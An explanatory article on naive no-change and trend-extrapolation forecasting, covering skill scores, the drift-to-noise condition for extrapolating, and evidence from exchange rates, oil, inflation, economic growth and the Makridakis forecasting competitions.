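# No-Change Forecasts and Trend Extrapolation: The Record in Technology, Economics and Science

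## No-change and trend forecasts, and how they are scored

A no-change forecast sets the future value of a quantity equal to its latest value. A trend forecast extends the quantity's past growth, usually as a constant percentage a year. Both need only the quantity's history, without a theory of what drives it or an expert's judgment. Statisticians and economists tend to call the no-change forecast the naive forecast, while meteorologists call it a persistence forecast. Meteorologists often measure other methods against it, especially over very short horizons, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry on the *persistence forecast*.

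Researchers have compared no-change and trend forecasts with each other, and with expert forecasts, on exchange rates, the cost of solar panels, epidemics and the abilities of AI systems. The trend forecast sometimes wins by a wide margin and sometimes loses to the no-change forecast. The result depends largely on how fast a quantity drifts relative to how much it fluctuates, and on how long a record the forecaster has for measuring the drift.

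A forecaster may choose a no-change forecast because they expect stability or because they cannot tell which way the change will go, according to *Naive forecast* from PollyVote, a project that combines predictions of US elections. Exchange rates illustrate the second reason. In *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes from Duke University, the daily changes in an exchange-rate series of about 4,000 observations show no significant correlation with the changes just before them. Past changes therefore do not help predict the direction of the next one, and the best guess for tomorrow is today's value, even though tomorrow's value will almost certainly differ.

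### Three meanings of "no change"

Take a quantity that reads 100, 120 and 144 in three successive years, and suppose a forecaster promises to assume that nothing changes. The promise could mean that the level stays at 144. It could mean that the yearly addition stays at 24, the latest one, or that the growth rate stays at 20%. The forecasts soon part company:

| What stays constant | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
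|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| The yearly addition | 168 | 192 | 216 | 384 |
| The growth rate | 173 | 207 | 249 | 892 |
| Nothing (addition shrinks by a fifth each year) | 163 | 179 | 191 | 230 |

No-change and trend forecasts are easy to confuse when the quantity is a stock that grows by a yearly flow, such as the number of machines in use. A forecast that sales will stay the same is a no-change forecast for sales but a linear trend forecast for the number of machines. A forecast that the number of machines will grow at a steady rate is an exponential trend forecast, and it implies that sales will rise every year. The term "no-change forecast" on its own refers to a forecast that the level will stay constant. For seasonal data, the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, on forecasting demand, describes a variant called the seasonal naive forecast, which uses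 last January's figure for next January.

The bottom row of the table is a damped trend. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, observed that most methods of the day let a trend run on unabated however far ahead the forecast looked, while recent evidence favoured damping or ignoring trends that were unlikely to persist. Their remedy was a damping factor φ between 0 and 1. In the version that Hyndman and Athanasopoulos set out in their textbook chapter *Trend methods*, the forecast h periods ahead is

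latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × latest trend.

The full method smooths the level and the trend over the whole record. The table uses only the last value, 144, and the last addition, 24, with φ = 0.8. The forecast rises by 19.2 in the first year, 15.4 in the second and 12.3 in the third. All the future additions sum to 96, so the forecast flattens out at 240. A φ of 0 would give the no-change forecast, and a φ of 1 would give a straight line. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos report that undamped linear trends tend to forecast too high, especially at long horizons. The right amount of damping depends on how long trends in a given field usually last.

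### Hindcasts, errors and skill

The forecast horizon is the time between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about, which is ten years in the last column of the table. Waiting that long to score a method is slow, so researchers often use hindcasts. A hindcast is a forecast made as if from a past date, with only the data available then, and scored on what followed. For example, a hindcast from the second year of the series above uses only 100 and 120. For the third year, the no-change method gives 120, which is 24 too low; adding a constant amount gives 140, which is 4 too low; and a constant growth rate gives 144, which is correct.

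Hindcasts can be influenced by what the forecaster already knows about the period being predicted. Christ (1993), in *Assessing Applied Econometric Results*, illustrated this with an economist who builds a model in 1992, fits it to data from 1950 to 1971 and uses it to predict 1972 to 1991. The economist doesn't fit the model to the later data, but knows about the 1973 oil crisis when choosing its variables. Christ argued that a model built in 1972 and scored over the same twenty years deserves more confidence, even if the two fit equally well, because it has passed a stricter test. The problem is greatest for methods with many choices to tune. A no-change forecast has none, and a simple trend has one, the number of past years used to measure growth.

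The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Suppose the next three values in the series are 160, 170 and 175. The no-change forecast misses by 16, 26 and 31, so its mean squared error is 631. The square root of that, about 25, is the size of a typical miss in the units of the data. The damped trend has a mean squared error of 112, the straight line 743 and the exponential 2,337.

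An error of 25 is neither large nor small until it has something to stand beside, and this is the purpose of a skill score. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, separates accuracy, the agreement between forecast and outcome, from skill, the accuracy relative to some unskilled reference such as chance, persistence or climatology (the long-run average). Weather forecasts can be accurate merely because the weather is easy to forecast. The guide's own example of a forecast with high quality and little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, and its skill against persistence would be close to nil as well. The glossary entry *Skill* gives the general formula:

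skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score).

A perfect forecast has a squared error of 0, so the formula reduces to one minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* gives the range as minus infinity to 1, and a score of 0 means the forecast is no better than the reference. Against the no-change forecast, the damped trend in the example scores 1 − 112/631, or 0.82, the straight line −0.18 and the exponential −2.7. These scores don't show that damping is better in general, because the slowdown in the example is invented. If growth had held at 20%, the exponential would have scored a perfect 1.

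The Brier score is the common measure for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

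The choice of reference can matter as much as the forecasts. *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, of which 304 out of 365, or 83%, were right. Random guesses that called rain equally often would have been right on 57% of days, and the skill against them is 0.61. But it rained on only 105 days, so calling every day dry would have been right 71% of the time, and the skill against that reference is only 0.42. A harder reference to beat is a forecast of a 29% chance every day, the year's actual frequency of rain. It has a Brier score of 0.205, where lower is better. The yes-or-no forecasts, read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, score 0.167, so their skill drops to 0.18. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, records general agreement that the reference should be whichever naive method is most accurate.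 He also points out that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence beats either alone, but says this result had had little effect on practice.

### When a trend beats no change

By that standard a trend should be the baseline for some quantities and no change for others, and a little algebra shows which. The model here comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who used it on the costs of dozens of technologies. They work with logarithms, because a constant percentage change is a constant step on a log scale. Let yₜ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Then

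yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock nₜ is a random step drawn anew each year, with mean zero and standard deviation K. This model is a random walk with drift. Each shock permanently changes the level, so forecast errors grow with the horizon even when the forecaster knows μ exactly. The older practice of fitting a straight line through the logged data instead treats each year's deviation from the line as lasting only that year.

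After τ years the walk has moved by μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. A no-change forecast ignores both parts, so its error is the whole of that movement. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ. They average zero, so the cross term with the drift vanishes. The expected squared error of the no-change forecast is

K²τ + μ²τ².

The trend forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. In that average all the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is the last value minus the first, divided by m. One freak value at either end will tilt the whole forecast. The estimate misses the true drift by the average of m past shocks, which has variance K²/m, and over τ years that mistake multiplies by τ. The future shocks are independent of the past ones, so the two sources of error add. The expected squared error of the trend forecast is

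K²τ + K²τ²/m = K²(τ + τ²/m),

a result that Farmer and Lafond trace back to work by Sampson in 1991. It assumes a known K. When the forecaster must estimate K from the same short record, squared errors measured in units of the estimated K swell by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.07 for 33 past changes but 2 for five.

Both forecasts bear the term K²τ, since nobody can foresee the shocks. Subtracting one error from the other leaves

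no-change error − trend error = τ²(μ² − K²/m).

The trend forecast is better when μ² is larger than K²/m, or equivalently when |μ|/K exceeds 1/√m. This condition doesn't depend on the horizon, so if extrapolation is the better forecast for next year, it is also the better forecast for twenty years out, as long as the model holds. The gap in expected squared error between the two forecasts grows with the square of the horizon.

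The quantity K/√m is the standard error of the estimated drift, so the rule is to extrapolate if the true drift is more than one standard error away from zero. This is a looser requirement than the usual tests of statistical significance. But nobody observes the true drift, and the square of the estimated drift overstates the square of the true drift by K²/m on average. After correcting for this, the estimate must be more than √2, or about 1.4, standard errors away from zero.

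By the same condition, a trend forecast needs a record of more than (K/μ)² past changes. That is also the horizon at which accumulated drift starts to outweigh accumulated noise. If a quantity has a drift (μ) of 10% a year and noise (K) of 15%, the forecast needs only three past changes, and drift outweighs noise from the third year on. With a drift of 2% and noise of 17%, the required record and the horizon are both about 72 years.

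### Solar modules and US corn

Those two pairs of numbers are Farmer and Lafond's estimates for the price of solar modules (μ = −0.10, K = 0.15) and for US corn (μ = −0.02, K = 0.17). Each series covers 34 years and so supplies 33 yearly changes. With m = 33 the threshold 1/√m is 0.17. Solar's ratio of drift to noise is 0.67 and clears it easily; corn's is 0.12 and does not. The formulas then give these expected errors, as square roots of the mean squared error in logarithms:

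| Horizon | Solar: trend | Solar: no change | Skill of trend | Corn: trend | Corn: no change | Skill of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.173 | 0.171 | −0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| 20 years | 0.85 | 2.11 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.26 |

A log error of 0.54 means a typical miss by a factor of about 1.7, and one of 1.11 means a factor of 3. For solar at ten years, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 1.225, of which 1.0 comes from ignoring the drift and the rest from unforeseeable shocks. The trend forecast replaces that 1.0 with an estimation error of 0.07. For corn, the trend forecast does worse, because estimating the drift adds 0.09 to the expected squared error and ignoring it adds only 0.04.

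At one year, the trend forecast for solar beats the no-change forecast by only 0.15 to 0.18, even though the trend is strong, and it would take many such forecasts to tell the two apart with any confidence. A difference that becomes very large at twenty years can easily go unnoticed in scores from short horizons.

### Correlated noise and broken trends

The arithmetic assumes that the drift is steady, that shocks are independent from year to year, and that there is no trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of growth or decline. Corn may not meet the second assumption. Farmer and Lafond also fit a version of the model in which a share θ of one year's shock carries over into the next. Their estimate of θ for corn is −1.00, the edge of the possible range. Taken literally, this means that every shock reverses completely a year later, so corn prices would scatter around a straight line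 instead of drifting away from it. Setting θ = −1 in the formulas reduces both ten-year errors, to 0.20 for the trend and 0.26 for no change, and reverses their order. Farmer and Lafond treat estimates at the edge of the range as a likely sign of a problem with the model or the fit, and 34 prices are too few to show whether the shocks really reverse. The corn example therefore illustrates how the formula works but is weak evidence about corn prices.

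Shocks that carry on in the same direction make the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on 53 improving technologies and found that a common θ of 0.63 best matched the forecast errors. With that value, the ten-year error for solar rises to 0.73 for the trend forecast and 1.19 for the no-change forecast, so the trend is still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

A trend break does more damage to a trend forecast. If solar prices had stopped falling on the day of the forecast, the expected ten-year error would have been 0.47 for the no-change forecast and 1.14 for the trend forecast. If the decline had halved to 5% a year, the no-change forecast would still have had a slightly smaller expected error, 0.69 against 0.74. The two errors are equal when the future decline is about 5.3% a year, a little more than half the past rate. In general, extrapolating a well-measured trend in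 full is more accurate than forecasting no change as long as the future rate is in the same direction and stays above roughly half the old one.

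## Exchange rates, inflation, oil prices and economic growth

The major currencies began to float against one another in March 1973, and within a few years economists had models that fitted past exchange rates reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared the models' forecasts with the no-change forecast to see whether they could also predict exchange rates.

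The three models in the test explained the dollar price of a foreign currency by differences between the two economies. The Frenkel–Bilson model used money supplies, real incomes and short-term interest rates, and assumed prices adjust at once, so a given sum buys the same goods in both countries. The Dornbusch–Frankel model let prices adjust slowly and added expected inflation. The Hooper–Morton model also added trade balances. The test covered the dollar against the West German mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted basket of currencies.

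Meese and Rogoff first fitted the models to data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this each month until June 1981. Such models need future money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Meese and Rogoff used the values that actually occurred, so bad guesses about the inputs could not explain a failure.

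Even so, none of the models had a lower root mean squared error than the no-change forecast at any horizon in the main test. The table gives the errors, roughly in per cent, for a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies because the link between money and prices had become unreliable in the 1970s.

| Dollar against | Horizon | No change | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
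|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 months | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 months | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Basket | 1 month | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Basket | 12 months | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

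The twelve-month skill scores against the no-change forecast range from −0.19 to −1.20. The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, typically missing the yen by 18% over a year. Meese and Rogoff found a few cases in which a model beat it. For example, the Hooper–Morton model beat it by 2% on the basket at twelve months when the past year's inflation was used to represent expected inflation. But these gains were small and did not hold across currencies or horizons.

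Purely statistical methods did no better overall. Extending the average past monthly change helped slightly for the pound at six and twelve months but did much worse for the yen and the basket. Meese and Rogoff pointed out that a no-change forecast can win even if exchange rates do not follow a random walk exactly. An approximately correct restriction, such as zero drift, can forecast better than a coefficient estimated from a short record.

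### Longer horizons

The economic models might have been correct but forecast badly because their coefficients were poorly estimated. To test this, Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, took the coefficients from theory and earlier studies instead of estimating them. They tried 150 combinations of values for the Frenkel–Bilson model, 330 for Dornbusch–Frankel and 660 for Hooper–Morton. No combination beat the no-change forecast at any horizon under twelve months.

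At 36 months, the best Frenkel–Bilson combination had an error about 30% smaller than the no-change forecast, and the best versions of the other two models had errors about 50% smaller. Meese and Rogoff urged caution about these gains because they had identified the best combinations only after seeing the results. The best combinations also changed from one horizon to the next, so a forecaster in 1976 would not have known which of the 660 versions to use.

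*Was It Real?* (1985), a follow-up by the same two economists, used a significance test that remains valid when long-horizon forecasts overlap. The models sometimes beat the no-change forecast over 1980–84, but their advantage came close to statistical significance only for the yen. In 1995 the economist Nelson Mark reported gains at long horizons that appeared to be significant. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual, in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, then tested newer models at horizons of one quarter, one year and five years. No model consistently beat the no-change forecast by mean squared error, though some predicted the direction of change better than chance.

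Barbara Rossi's 2013 review, *Exchange Rate Predictability*, concluded that whether exchange rates can be forecast depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of scoring. Simple linear models with few estimated coefficients succeeded most often. Success was also more common with two predictors that Meese and Rogoff had not tested: a country's net foreign assets, and the variables that central banks respond to when they set interest rates. The no-change forecast without drift was the hardest baseline to beat. Exchange rates are therefore sometimes predictable, but to make use of this, a forecaster has to know in advance which of these successes will last.

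### Why traded prices have little drift

If most currency traders expected the yen to rise by 10% over the next month, they would buy yen now, pushing up the price until little of the expected rise remained. A modest expected drift can persist if it compensates investors for a difference in interest rates or for risk. The price still moves a great deal because it responds to news that nobody knows in advance.

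By the drift-to-noise rule, extrapolating such a drift is of little use to a forecaster. The yen's one-month error of 3.7% is a fair estimate of its monthly noise. In November 1976 there were only 44 monthly changes on record under floating rates, so extrapolation would help on average only if the drift exceeded 3.7%/√44, which is 0.56% a month or nearly 7% a year. For a drift of 2% a year, the forecaster would need about 41 years of monthly data.

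The yen moved in long swings in those years. If its monthly changes had been independent, the no-change forecast's twelve-month error would have been √12 times its one-month error, or about 13%, but it was 18%. Past changes did not show when a swing would end, though. Traders' own forecasts, as reflected in the forward rate at which they agree today to exchange currencies on a later date, beat the no-change forecast in only one of the main comparisons that Meese and Rogoff listed, the mark at twelve months.

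Solar modules differ from currencies because, even if everyone expects modules to be cheaper in ten years, nobody can buy those future modules and sell them today. A foreseeable fall in production costs can therefore continue for decades without already being reflected in today's price. Prediction-market prices are more like currencies in this respect, which makes them hard baselines for AI forecasters to beat.

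### Which latest value?

The latest value used in a no-change forecast can mean different things, because many economic statistics are monthly averages. On 30 June, a forecaster predicting July's average exchange rate could use June's average or that day's rate. June's average is centred on the middle of the month, so it is about two weeks out of date.

If the daily rate follows a random walk, the errors of the two forecasts can be calculated. Let a month have n trading days, and let each daily change have variance σ². The last rate of June misses July's average by an expected squared error of about nσ²/3, because changes late in July affect only a few of the days in the average. June's average has the same error plus its own distance from the end-of-June rate, which adds about another nσ²/3, so its squared error is about twice as large. For 21 trading days, the exact ratio of the last rate's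 squared error to that of June's average is 0.54, and the ratio of root mean squared errors is 0.73. The last rate therefore has a skill of 0.46 against June's average, although both are no-change forecasts and neither requires any insight into the currency.

McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, measured the effect in real data. They made monthly forecasts for 83 countries from January 2004 to September 2022, using only the data available at the time. They forecast both nominal rates, which are quoted in the market, and real rates, which adjust for differences in price levels. For each they compared bilateral rates, between two currencies, with effective rates, which average a currency's value against those of its trading partners. One month ahead, the end-of-month forecast of the median country's bilateral nominal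 rate had 0.76 times the error of the month-average forecast, close to the theoretical 0.73. The ratio was 0.87 for bilateral real rates and 0.97 for real effective rates. By twelve months ahead the difference had disappeared, because a two-week lag in the data matters little over a year.

The choice of baseline largely decided whether models appeared to work. McCarthy and Snudden fitted a simple model to end-of-month rates, used it to predict the next month's average and counted the countries in which it had a significantly smaller squared error than each baseline:

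| Type of exchange rate | Significantly better than the month-average baseline | Significantly better than the end-of-month baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral nominal | 74% of countries | 3% |
| Bilateral real | 79% | 19% |
| Nominal effective | 49% | 28% |
| Real effective | 55% | 46% |

For nominal bilateral rates, nearly all the apparent predictability came from the stale baseline. A figure of 3% of countries is no more than chance would produce at a 5% significance level. The statistician Holbrook Working had already shown in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes successive changes look correlated. For that reason, Meese and Rogoff used single-day rates for the mark, the yen and the pound. They used averages of daily rates for their currency basket, and the models failed to beat even that easier baseline.

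McCarthy and Snudden describe it as a new finding that real effective exchange rates remained partly predictable against the stricter baseline, the end-of-month no-change forecast, but the gain was modest. One month ahead, the best models had a median error ratio of about 0.95 against the month-average baseline, compared with 0.97 for the end-of-month no-change forecast. At twelve months the models were no better than no change, and some were slightly worse.

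### Oil prices

Oil is also traded, and traders can store it. If they expect a sharp price rise, they can buy and store more oil now, which raises today's price and reduces the rise still to come. Central banks and companies have nevertheless often treated the price of oil futures, contracts for delivery at a later date, as a forecast of future oil prices.

Alquist and Kilian (2010) compared oil price forecasts from futures prices, econometric models and surveys of professional forecasters with the no-change forecast, at horizons of one to twelve months, for the period from January 1991 to February 2007. The no-change forecast tended to be more accurate than the econometric models at every horizon and was much more accurate than the surveys. The surveys' poor performance is more striking, because respondents could have submitted the current price as their forecast.

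The US Energy Information Administration long relied mainly on judgment for its short-term oil price forecasts, and *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) documented that these had not been particularly successful against the no-change forecast either. Economists have since built models that do beat it when tested on past data. It is less clear how far to trust those gains, because oil prices alternate between calm stretches, long climbs and sudden falls, and a method that suits one of these may fail in the next. Where the target is a monthly average price, part of a gain could also come from a baseline that uses an out-of-date price, as it did for currencies.

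### Inflation

The general price level clearly drifts upward in almost any decade, and traders do not set it in a single market, so forecasters usually predict its growth rate, inflation. A no-change forecast for inflation is a trend forecast for the price level.

For decades the main rival to this forecast was the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation. In its modern form, inflation rises when unemployment is below some threshold and falls when unemployment is above it. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared forecasts from such models with the assumption that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last year. They tested 264 versions on the period from 1984 to 1999, varying the measure of inflation, the indicator of economic activity and the number of past values. The models' errors were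 between 0.99 and 1.94 times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

They also scored the inflation forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings, which were public only up to 1996. The error of these forecasts was 1.01 times that of the no-change forecast, effectively a tie, although the staff had much more data and expertise than the no-change rule requires.

The relation between unemployment and inflation had weakened. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), an account of the study, explains that data from 1960 to 1983 implied that with unemployment at 4%, inflation would rise by about one percentage point over the following year, while data from 1984 to 1999 implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. A model fitted to the earlier period would have kept predicting increases in inflation that did not occur.

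Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, ran 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to 2008 and found that the result depended heavily on the years tested. Their baseline splits inflation into a slowly drifting underlying rate and temporary noise, and lets the size of each vary over time. Its forecast is the current estimate of the underlying rate, so it is a no-change forecast with the temporary noise filtered out. The next table converts their one-year-ahead results for consumer prices into errors in percentage points.

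| Forecast period | Last year's inflation | Filtered underlying rate | Model with unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 2.45 | 1.99 | 1.91 |
| 1977–1984 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.43 |

Using unemployment to forecast inflation improved accuracy in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation rose and fell by large amounts, but made forecasts worse after 1993. All three methods had much smaller errors in the 1990s, but the simple forecasts had become harder to beat.

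Stock and Watson also found that their Phillips curve models did best when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal rate, and did worse than the baseline when it was close to normal. This makes sense, since a small gap is little help in forecasting and estimating its effect adds error. But they calculated the normal rate using later data that a forecaster would not have had, so the pattern was not yet a usable rule. The comparisons for 1990 to 2003 also include only 14 one-year forecasts that do not overlap, and ratios of errors from 14 observations vary a good deal by chance.

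Weak baselines were a problem for inflation forecasts too. Inoue and Kilian reported in 2008 that a model using 30 predictors had an error 20% smaller than a standard statistical forecast based only on past inflation. Stock and Watson attribute the size of that gain partly to the baseline, which was less accurate over much of the period than using last year's inflation as the forecast, and partly to the inclusion of 1983. Surveys of forecasters, unlike the surveys of oil prices, did well against a strong baseline. In a comparison by Ang, Bekaert and Wei covering 1985 to 2002, they nearly always beat the best purely statistical forecast of the inflation measures that respondents were asked about.

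### Economic growth

A forecast that a country will keep growing at its recent pace is also a no-change forecast, applied to the growth rate. It can do badly even though output almost always rises, because the growth rate changes. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers made this argument about China and India in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by values closer to the average. They called it the most prominent feature of the data on economic growth, and criticised forecasters for extending recent growth despite it.

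In a 1993 study with William Easterly and Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that the correlation between countries' growth in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. Country characteristics such as education levels were much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades, so they could not explain most of the changes in growth.

Those correlations are low enough to rule out the no-change forecast as a baseline for growth rates. Suppose that growth has the same average and the same variance, σ², in both decades, and that the correlation between them is r. The expected squared errors are then:

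- no change in the growth rate: 2(1 − r)σ²
- the average of all countries: σ²
- the average plus r times the country's recent distance from it: (1 − r²)σ²

The no-change forecast beats the long-run average only if the correlation r is above 0.5. When r is 0.3, the no-change forecast has a squared error of 1.4σ², compared with 0.91σ² for a weighted combination of the two, which Murphy recommended for weather forecasts. At such low correlations, most of the weight goes to the average.

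China's later growth tests the 2014 warning. By official figures, output per person grew by roughly 9.5% a year from 2005 to 2014 and by roughly 5.5% a year from 2015 to 2024. The no-change forecast was therefore about 4 points too high. A forecast of 2% a year, the approximate average growth per person across countries, would have been about 3.5 points too low. Weighting the two forecasts with r at 0.3 gives 4.25%, which is closer than either but still too low.

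Pritchett and Summers argued that rapid growth often ends in a sudden drop, that this was more likely in China because of state control and corruption, and that forecasters should consider a much wider range of outcomes. They did not predict that growth would fall to the average by a particular date. Apart from the pandemic years, China's slowdown was mostly gradual. One country's record cannot establish how fast growth usually regresses to the average, but it does show how the forecast error grows over time. Ten years at 9.5% multiplies output per person by about 2.5 and ten years at 5.5% by about 1.7, so the no-change forecast for growth would have put China's output per person in 2024 about 45% too high.

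## Forecasting competitions on thousands of series

The tests on currencies, oil and inflation each used only a few series, and the most accurate method often depended on the years chosen. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis tried to avoid this problem by running many methods on hundreds of unrelated series and comparing their average errors. Such contests were controversial at first, according to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Six Makridakis competitions, named M to M6, have taken place since 1982.

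### The first competition

For the first competition, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, collected 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly series, 1,001 in all, covering companies, industries, national economies and populations. They withheld the last 18 months, eight quarters or six years of each series, and experts in 24 methods forecast the missing values from the earlier ones. Most methods ran automatically, but Box–Jenkins required an analyst to study each series and choose a model for it, which took more than an hour per series. The specialists in that method and two others therefore forecast only 111 of the series.

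The series had different units, so the organisers relied heavily on percentage errors. The mean absolute percentage error averages the size of each miss as a share of the true value. A few very bad forecasts can dominate it, and the organisers left out some series with errors above 1,000%. They also reported medians, squared errors and average ranks, and the order of the methods changed with the measure.

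The competitions included a plain no-change forecast and a seasonally adjusted one, which removes the usual seasonal pattern, carries the last value forward and puts the pattern back. Like the plain version, single exponential smoothing forecasts a flat line, but at an average of past values that gives older ones less weight. Holt's method adds a straight-line trend, estimated with the same kind of weighting.

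Over all the data, Holt's method, which extrapolates a linear trend, and single smoothing, which gives a flat forecast, had almost the same average rank. Holt's method ranked significantly better on yearly, quarterly and national economic series, while single smoothing ranked significantly better on monthly and company-level series. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that randomness matters much more in monthly and company data, leaving little for sophisticated methods to detect. The drift-to-noise rule predicts the same pattern, since drift accumulates faster than noise as the interval lengthens.

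Another finding fits the rule less well. If the drift is steady, a longer record should help the trend forecaster, but preliminary work by the organisers found no sign that the methods' relative accuracy changed as the number of data points grew. One possible reason is that the drift in many of these series soon changed.

### The damped trend, step by step

Linear trends usually overshot at long horizons, and the damped trend was Gardner and McKenzie's answer. Their method keeps a running estimate of the level and the trend, and corrects both whenever a new value arrives:

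- error = new value − (old level + φ × old trend)
- new level = old level + φ × old trend + α × error
- new trend = φ × old trend + αγ × error

The constants α and γ lie between 0 and 1 and set how strongly the method adjusts to a forecast error. For the earlier series 100, 120, 144, with a level of 144, a trend of 24 and a φ of 0.8, the forecast for the next year is 144 + 19.2 = 163.2. If the actual value is 160 and α and γ are both 0.5, the error is −3.2, the new level is 161.6 and the new trend is 18.4. The next forecast is then 161.6 + 0.8 × 18.4, or 176.3, and the forecasts further ahead level off at 235.

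A computer chooses α, γ and φ separately for each series, using the values that would have given the smallest squared one-step-ahead errors on past data. The choice of φ has a large effect on long-range forecasts, because total forecast growth over all future periods is φ/(1 − φ) times the latest trend. This multiple is 4 for a φ of 0.8, 9 for 0.9 and 49 for 0.98.

Gardner and McKenzie ran the method on the 1,001 series and compared it with Holt's linear trend. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors.

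| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Linear trend, Gardner and McKenzie's version | Linear trend, as run in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 48.3 |
| All | 16.2 | 18.1 | 22.9 |

Errors dip between six and twelve steps because only monthly series are forecast beyond eight steps, and twelve months is much shorter than six years.

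The two linear columns differ only in how the method gets its starting level and trend. The 1982 procedure ran backwards through the data and often produced negative starting values, while Gardner and McKenzie fitted a straight line. This change accounts for 4.8 points of the 6.7-point difference between the 1982 result and the damped trend, and damping accounts for the other 1.9. Part of the linear trend's poor reputation therefore came from a flaw in how the organisers ran the method.

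The median error improved less, at 8.4% against 8.8%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large misses. In the subsample of 111 series, the method improved accuracy on the quarterly and monthly data, where the fitted φ was below 1 for more than 70% of the series. Most yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about 20% of them and was about as accurate as the linear trend.

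Damping every trend can also produce large errors. Rudolf Lewandowski's FORSYS, a commercial system widely used in Europe, damped each trend according to how noisy the series was. It had some of the best median errors in the competition but a poor mean error, because its forecasts fell far below the outcome when a series had a strong trend.

### From M3 to M6

The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* describes the third round, published in 2000, as a replication with more methods, more participants and 3,003 series. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series. Both used a symmetric percentage error, which divides the difference between the forecast and the outcome by the average of the two. All the methods in the table adjust for seasonal patterns.

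| Method | M3, 1 step ahead | M3, 6 steps | M3, 18 steps | M3, all | M4, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.5 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| Linear trend (Holt) | 9.0 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Average of single, linear and damped smoothing | 8.9 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 12.3 |

The linear trend beat the no-change forecast in M3 and narrowly lost to it in M4. The damped trend beat both methods in both competitions, though by modest amounts. In M3, its error was 12% lower than the no-change forecast's. Averaging the three smoothing methods reduced the error slightly more.

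Theta, the most accurate method in M3, is less new and less complicated than it first looked. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that it amounts to single exponential smoothing plus a trend with half the slope of a straight line fitted to the past data.

Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, explained the method's success by its flexibility. Depending on the fitted constants, it can reduce to any of at least ten simpler methods, from a random walk to a straight line. When they fitted it to the M3 series, the trend was damped in 84% of cases if the starting values came from the first five observations, and in 70% if they came from the whole record. Switching from the first procedure to the second raised the share of yearly series with an undamped trend from 29% to 43%, but the overall forecast error barely changed (13.5% and 13.8%). So it is often impossible to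 tell from the data whether a trend is fading. The fitted damping parameter, φ, can also be read as a measure of how likely a trend is to persist from one period to the next.

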